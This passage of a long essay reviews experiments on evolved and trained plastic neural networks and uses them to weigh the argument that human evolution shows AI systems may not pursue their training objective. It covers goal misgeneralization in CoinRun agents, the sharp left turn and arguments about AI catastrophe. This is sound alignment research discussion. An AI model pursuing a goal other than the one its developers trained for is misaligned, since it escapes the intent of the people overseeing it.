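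The robot's reward network favours only movement in the original direction, and Pedersen acknowledges that it could not reward a different goal. If the experimenter started to score movement in the opposite direction, the robot would presumably keep learning to walk in the original one, and would relearn this after an injury. This would be a more persistent kind of goal misgeneralization than the CoinRun agent's, because further learning would restore the old goal instead of correcting it. Pedersen does not test this limit, but suggests giving the reward network a description of the current goal as an additional input.

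An inherited learning signal doesn't always restrict an agent to the directions used in the outer search. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) evolved a loss function, the quantity that an agent changes its weights to reduce. According to *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), the outer search used only targets to the east of the agent's starting point, but the evolved loss also worked for targets to the west. The objective in both cases was to reach the target.

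### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints up to 2026 found no experiment that put an evolved plastic network's reward signal in conflict with its outer objective, though one may exist elsewhere. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) has some of what such an experiment would need. Its simulated animals inherit weights that turn food, actions and sensor readings into reward, while their energy affects whether they survive. What an animal finds rewarding could therefore differ from what keeps it alive. But these animals, too, learn by PPO. Pedersen suggests a design closer to the missing experiment, in which an evolved reward network would control a Hebbian network's plasticity, as neuromodulation does.

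One way to test whether a plastic agent pursues the outer objective is to give it two sources of information about that objective that always agreed during evolution, and then make them disagree. Simulated bees, for example, could sense both the sweetness of a flower and the energy they gained from it, with energy as the outer objective. After evolution, the experimenter would make some flowers sweet but without energy, and include ordinary flowers to check that the bees could still forage. The bees would have the information they needed to learn which flowers to avoid, and the form of the plasticity rule would not determine in advance whether they did. Simply giving an agent a false reward would not be very informative, because an agent that can sense nothing else about the objective can only follow the signal or ignore it.

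## The claim that evolution built learning machinery rather than values, from 2021

The evolution of the human brain is the usual example of a two-level search in the debate over the goals of AI systems. People do not pursue what evolution selected for, so AI systems may not pursue what their developers train them for. Since 2021, several writers have replied that evolution built people's learning machinery, that their values arise from the learning, and that evolution therefore provides little evidence about AI. Experiments on plastic networks are relevant to both the argument and the reply.

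### The argument from evolution

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. Humans evolved under pressure to increase it, yet few people try to, and many use contraception. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer in which you die now and something made of your atoms devotes itself entirely to spreading your genes. Anyone who valued genetic fitness above all else would gladly accept.

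*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* summarizes an argument some people draw from this. They argue that in the only known case of a process creating general intelligence, the intelligence did not adopt the process's objective, so an AI will not adopt its training objective by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and again with Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book for relying on such comparisons and quotes its conclusion that a mature AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and almost certain to differ from human ones.

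That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that an AI might not adopt its training objective. A single case can show that a mismatch is possible, but not that it is nearly certain. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, are a clear case of goal misgeneralization in a trained AI, so evolution is no longer needed to show that a mismatch is possible. The remaining dispute is whether human evolution provides further evidence about how often such mismatches occur or how large they are.

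### The learning-machinery claim

Byrnes (2021) offered a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Byrnes compared engineers to evolution, the code they write to the genome, the AI's training to a person's learning, and what the trained AI does to an adult's thoughts and actions.

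Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed related arguments in 2022 and 2023. Together, the three writers' essays support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The genome specifies a learning process and a reward system, and a person's values come from running these in a particular environment.
2. The genome cannot refer directly to the concepts that a brain learns, so it cannot directly make a person value them.
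3. Gradient descent changes an AI's thinking directly, whereas evolution could change human thinking only through the genome.
4. Evolution's failure to make people pursue genetic fitness therefore says little about what AI systems will pursue.

Pope argued in 2022 that once you know a person's learning process, reward system and environment, knowing about evolution gives you no further information about that person's values. Evolution can still have influenced those values by shaping the reward system, so the slogan "learning machinery rather than values" is misleading if it is taken to mean that evolution did not affect what people come to care about.

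Pope argued that people's values have a fairly understandable relation to what they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them. But Pope did not claim that learning makes people pursue reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a family member, because of values they had already acquired. As a rough guide to how an AI's values might relate to its training, Pope gave human learning a weight of 60% and human evolution 4%, but later put more weight on results from machine learning.

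### What the genome specifies

Byrnes argues for the first premise from the size of the genome. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses. That is less than one bit for every 12,500 synapses. Byrnes later conceded that a brain stores less than its number of synapses suggests, since a perfectly regular grid of synapses would store nothing. But he still thinks that almost all of a person's knowledge must come from learning.

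Robots with plastic synapses show that an outer optimizer can produce competent behaviour without passing on any weights. Najarro and Risi's quadruped starts each lifetime with random weights and soon walks. This supports the premise only by showing that such an arrangement can work. The robot's genome also has far more capacity per connection than any animal's, because it stores five numbers for each connection, which take 160 bits at ordinary computer precision. Floreano and Urzelai's wheeled robots are a closer comparison, with less than half a bit per connection, but that is still about 5,000 times what the human genome could supply.

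These genomes encoded behaviour even though the outer optimizer adjusted only learning rules. The quadruped's rules probably store much of one particular gait, and the MetaNCA rule stores nearly everything its image classifiers can do. Knowing that evolution optimized the brain's learning rules would therefore not settle whether it specified any particular behaviour or preference.

Byrnes explains why evolution might favour real learning. An outer optimizer that can store knowledge will tend to do so, because a learner that already knows a subject has little need to learn it. But the genome is too small to store most of what a person knows.

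The experiments suggest that limited storage alone doesn't make a learning rule general. Pedersen and colleagues' 565-parameter rules became general only when the wiring varied during evolution, and Chalmers's single shared rule did so only when it evolved on about ten tasks. If the same is true of animals, how general their learning is depends on how varied their ancestors' lives were, as well as on how little a genome can hold.

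The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whose genomic bottleneck inspired the experiments on shared rules, started from the same limit on what the genome can store in 2019, but emphasized what animals don't have to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome encodes compact instructions for wiring a brain that is already highly structured at birth. In his view, this structure also helps animals learn quickly, and it accounts for much of what might be credited to a powerful learning algorithm.

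Miconi's withheld-task experiment fits Zador's view well, since lifetime learning made only small changes to what the network had inherited. Byrnes accepts that animals start life with instincts and impressive abilities, but he reserves the word "knowledge" for a web of concepts that supports prediction and planning. So he and Zador disagree partly about what to call the things animals inherit, and partly about how much of human behaviour those things explain. Experiments on robots with a few thousand connections can't settle the second question.

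The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a different objection in *The heritability of human values*, aimed at Pope and Turner's "shard theory". According to that theory, values form as rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to those rewards. He argued that genetic differences partly explain why people differ in their values, which would be surprising if genes supplied only a simple, general learning system.

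This is evidence that genes affect values, but it doesn't show that genes encode them. Niv and colleagues' simulated bees explored more if they inherited a positive D coefficient, although no gene encoded exploration. The difference was heritable, but it came entirely from a learning rule. Human genes could likewise affect values by changing how fast people learn or how strongly they respond to particular rewards.

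A comment under *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the inherited reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. If that is even roughly right, genes can't specify each of a person's desires individually. But a few thousand lines could still specify many separate rewards, and Miller and Byrnes both expect the human reward system to be complicated.

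### Whether the genome can reach learned concepts

The second premise comes from Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose you want to make an AI value trees by rewarding it according to how many trees it believes exist. You can't write that program before training, because you don't yet know which neurons will represent trees. Turner argues that the genome faces the same problem. It cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person thinks about death and then produces fear, because the concept of death forms during life, and probably not in a predictable place in the brain.

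Sensory signals, by contrast, arrive in predictable places. The genome could therefore encode a circuit that connects a simple detector of cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye and triggers reward when the detector responds. Turner accepts circuits of this kind but doubts that the genome can encode detectors for thoughts about family, another person's status or cheating on a partner.

Turner cites the brains of people born blind to answer the objection that people's brains develop so similarly that the genome could rely on a concept's usual location. Their brains organize themselves very differently, so a circuit that depended on the usual location of the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they care about other people too. After a conversation with another researcher, Turner raised his estimate of the chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought to 8%, and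 he later lowered it to 3%.

Biology offers several ways around the problem:

- **Specific inherited rewards.** Miller points out that an animal cannot learn whom to mate with from the number of its surviving offspring, because that information comes weeks or years too late. Some invertebrates die before they ever see their young. Selection must therefore have supplied fairly specific preferences in advance.
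- **Older control systems.** A reply to Turner notes that organisms regulated hunger and danger long before they had complex brains. A newer brain that learns to predict signals from the body will form concepts already tied to those signals. Thinking about a dangerous person with a weapon can then trigger an ancient fear response, although no gene refers to weapons.
- **Temporary stand-ins.** Another reply uses imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its parent. A crude inherited circuit responds to large moving things nearby, which are usually the parents. The chick's brain then learns to recognize the parents in detail. If a human is there instead, the chick may follow the human.

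Turner answers that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it doesn't require the genome to find a learned concept. He agrees that he should have discussed the older control systems, but asks for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. Miller's case needn't conflict with the premise either, because a preference for a smell or a body shape can work through the senses. These mechanisms would still let genes influence values a great deal, and the premise allows this because "inaccessible" doesn't mean "beyond genetic influence".

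An experiment by Giannakakis and colleagues shows on a small scale how evolution can use what an agent learns. One agent learned to give good food a negative value, and its static steering network had evolved to treat negative values as good. The evolved network could give the learned value a motivational meaning because that value always arrived at the same place.

In Pedersen and colleagues' randomly wired networks, by contrast, no evolved parameter belonged to a particular connection, so evolution had no fixed location to which it could attach a response. Together, the two experiments support a conditional version of Turner's premise, that an outer optimizer can attach a fixed response to something learned if the learned signal appears in a predictable location. They don't show how predictable such locations are in a brain, and the agents learned nothing as abstract as death or family.

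An outer optimizer can also give an agent a lasting preference without locating any concept the agent has learned. Pedersen's robot learned to walk during its lifetime, but its inherited reward network already determined which direction it would be rewarded for walking in. Even if Turner is right that the genome cannot locate a person's concept of family, the genome may still reliably lead people to care about their families.

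### One-level and two-level training

The third premise contrasts gradient descent with evolution, and Barnett and colleagues state it most clearly. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an individual learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They compare this to the difference between training a network and training an algorithm that then trains a network. In the second case, it isn't surprising if the final network has quirks that nobody could predict from the objective used to train the algorithm. They don't think this tells us much about networks that developers train directly.

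The comparison combines two separate differences. One is the search method, evolution or gradient descent. The other is whether the search sets the working weights or sets how they will change during a lifetime. Either method can do either job:

| Outer optimizer | It sets the working weights | It sets how weights change during a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Najarro and Risi's static robots | Najarro and Risi's plastic robots; Niv and colleagues' bees |
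| Gradient descent | Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents | Miconi and colleagues' networks with differentiable plasticity |

Differentiable plasticity also trains fixed weights, so the division is imperfect. But it shows that gradient descent can play the role that evolution plays in humans. The premise should therefore be that one-level training acts directly on a network's behaviour, whichever search method it uses. Ordinary AI training then differs from human evolution because it has one level, and that advantage would shrink if developers began training AI systems to learn as animals do.

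Barnett and colleagues conclude that direct training produces a much closer and more predictable relation between training data and behaviour. Their example is a person who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to agree. The CoinRun results partly support this. Moving the coin in a few training levels improved the agents' behaviour, so the data did shape what they pursued. But without such levels the agents learned the wrong goal, even though gradient descent had set all their weights directly and they did no lifetime learning.

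Two-level training seems to add a further source of variation. With the same outer objective, Miconi and colleagues' self-modulating networks came to signal reward in opposite ways, Niv and colleagues' bees explored to different degrees, and two of Miconi and Kay's networks learned in a way that could not join two lists. None of these differences in learning shows a different goal. To find out whether goal misgeneralization is more common with two-level training, someone would have to train static and plastic agents on the same game levels, move the coin, and count how often each kind ignores it.

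The distinction between one and two levels is also unclear in language models, because training that sets only fixed weights can still produce a system that learns. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but it can pick up a pattern from its input and use that pattern a few sentences later. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, can learn this way, though he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. Static recurrent networks do something similar when they store a recent fact in their activity.

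Another reason Byrnes expected AI development to differ from evolution was that people design learning algorithms themselves. Learning algorithms are slow to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so human designers have an advantage over an automated search that must run each candidate many times. He described meta-learning research as tuning parameters within human-designed algorithms, and added that any exceptions had not produced the best results.

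The results of the plasticity experiments mostly support his view. Chalmers's search rediscovered the delta rule, which engineers already knew, and on HalfCheetah a large static network trained by PPO beat every plastic one. But "tuning" is an odd description of a search over 61,440 coefficients whose combined effect Najarro and Risi could not determine by inspection. People supplied the general form of the ABCD rule, while evolution determined what the rules did together. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues had already evolved the form of a rule itself. Learning rules have therefore been designed automatically on a small scale, although this hasn't displaced human design.

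### How much evolution's record says about AI

The claim that evolution built learning machinery applies to abilities as well as values. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities jump suddenly and its good behaviour does not survive the change, and they cite how quickly humans overtook other animals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that speed to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in one generation, while evolution makes only one, and nearly everything the brain learned is lost when it dies.

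Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI, because developers do not delete a learner after billions of learning steps and then make one small change to its successor. He does think AI progress could speed up suddenly for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

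Plastic-network experiments use the arrangement Pope describes, but on too small a scale to test his explanation. The quadruped's lifetime has 1,000 steps, about a millionth of Pope's figure for a human generation, and no robot passes anything on to the next. Pope also argues that a computation-heavy inner loop is inefficient. He cites MAML, which used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later work that performed about as well with almost none of it. Miconi and colleagues' character-recognition network also needed plasticity only in its last layer. In both cases the learner faced new examples of a familiar kind of problem, where inherited features help most.

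Pope argued in 2022 that evolution could not have made people pursue genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. People therefore could not vary in how much they valued it, and selection works only on variation. Hubinger and colleagues had made the related argument in 2019 that early humans could not infer the existence of DNA from anything they saw, so the genome would have had to supply a model of it. A robot without a reward input is in a similar position when the experimenter changes the score. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, can learn what its developers want, which weakens the argument from evolution. But the CoinRun agent could see the coin and still ignored it, so making an objective visible does not ensure that an agent will pursue it.

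Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, drew a less comforting lesson in comments on Pope's argument. Dai suggested that evolution may have produced desires for sex, food and other imperfect stand-ins for genetic fitness because fitness itself was too hard a target. If so, the lesson is to choose an easier target, but AI developers may not have that choice. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one failure would end everything. One reply was that frequent feedback within a lifetime can teach human values, so an agent could be expected to acquire them fairly reliably.

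Wei Dai answered that some people care about things that give no such feedback, such as the very distant future. He also asked how an AI would come to care about doing what is right, when philosophers don't agree on what that means. Both points are difficult for a simple account in which values come from whatever a person has found rewarding. The experiments can show whether behaviour departs from an objective, but not how a person comes to endorse or reject one, because their agents receive feedback within a single short lifetime and have nothing that resembles a considered moral view.

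Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disputes the starting point instead. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, so evolution did very well by its own measure. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out this way, and none are known. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that few people consciously try to spread their genes.

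The main objection in the replies is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. For example, suppose that carriers of a gene leave 1.1 offspring each and non-carriers leave one, but that the gene also harms everyone nearby, so that both numbers have halved by the time every organism carries it. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. By then each organism leaves 0.55 offspring and the population is shrinking. Cannell responds that selection among groups and species works against such genes, while his critics think this effect is much weaker.

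The experiments avoid this dispute because the experimenter writes down the outer objective. They also show why Cannell's evidence doesn't answer the original argument. A large human population, like a robot's good score on an unfamiliar body, shows that the behaviour still serves the objective, but not that the agent pursues it. The distinction matters if conditions change again. Cannell's evidence is reassuring about how well a species can do by pursuing stand-ins for genetic fitness, but people can still deliberately reduce their fitness by using contraception.

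### The exchanges of 2025 and 2026

After Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers do try to produce systems that behave well in them. Developers can test an AI in many settings, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also shape it more finely than selection among genomes allows, and partly look inside it.

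One defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the role of the analogy. On this reading, evolution illustrates only that the relation between training and preferences is complicated. The book's pessimism also depends on further claims, such as the claim that some problems stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AI systems. If this reading is right, the book's argument does not fail just because the analogy does. But the case for near-certain disaster then has to come from those further claims, which evolution does little to support.

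Results from plastic networks give MacAskill some support. Experimenters got more general rules when they deliberately varied the tasks or the wiring, whereas no one directed natural selection in this way. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, prefers a comparison with animal breeding for the same reason, since breeders choose which traits to favour. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but might not far beyond it. Urzelai and Floreano's old objection that the experimenter has to know in advance what is likely to change applies here too.

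*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) goes further and recommends dropping the comparison. It argues that nobody would estimate the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars if they had direct evidence about that war. Likewise, it says, even poor evidence about how trained AI systems behave in new conditions is better than evidence about human evolution. The essay accepts only the weakest conclusion, that a process can select for one thing and produce something that wants another. A reader replied that the general argument never depended on evolution, which is just one illustration of the point that a good training score doesn't reveal how a system achieves it.

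That reader's version is the most defensible, and it also makes evolution less important. Small networks illustrate the same point, with the advantage that someone can repeat the experiment after moving the coin or changing the flowers. Yet the two sides have made little use of networks with evolved or trained plasticity. Neither Byrnes nor Barnett and colleagues cite such an experiment, and Pope's examples of research on two-level training are MAML and the automated search for network designs.

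Miller comes closest, with an experiment that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived among carnivores, food and obstacles, and inherited two networks. One chose actions, starting from inherited weights that changed during life. The other had fixed weights and rated the creature's situation, and the creature learned to act in ways that raised this rating. In the first generations the ratings were mostly useless, so creatures could become steadily better at running towards carnivores. Selection gradually produced creatures that learned to seek food and avoid danger. The learning machinery that evolved in this experiment included an inherited standard of what was good.
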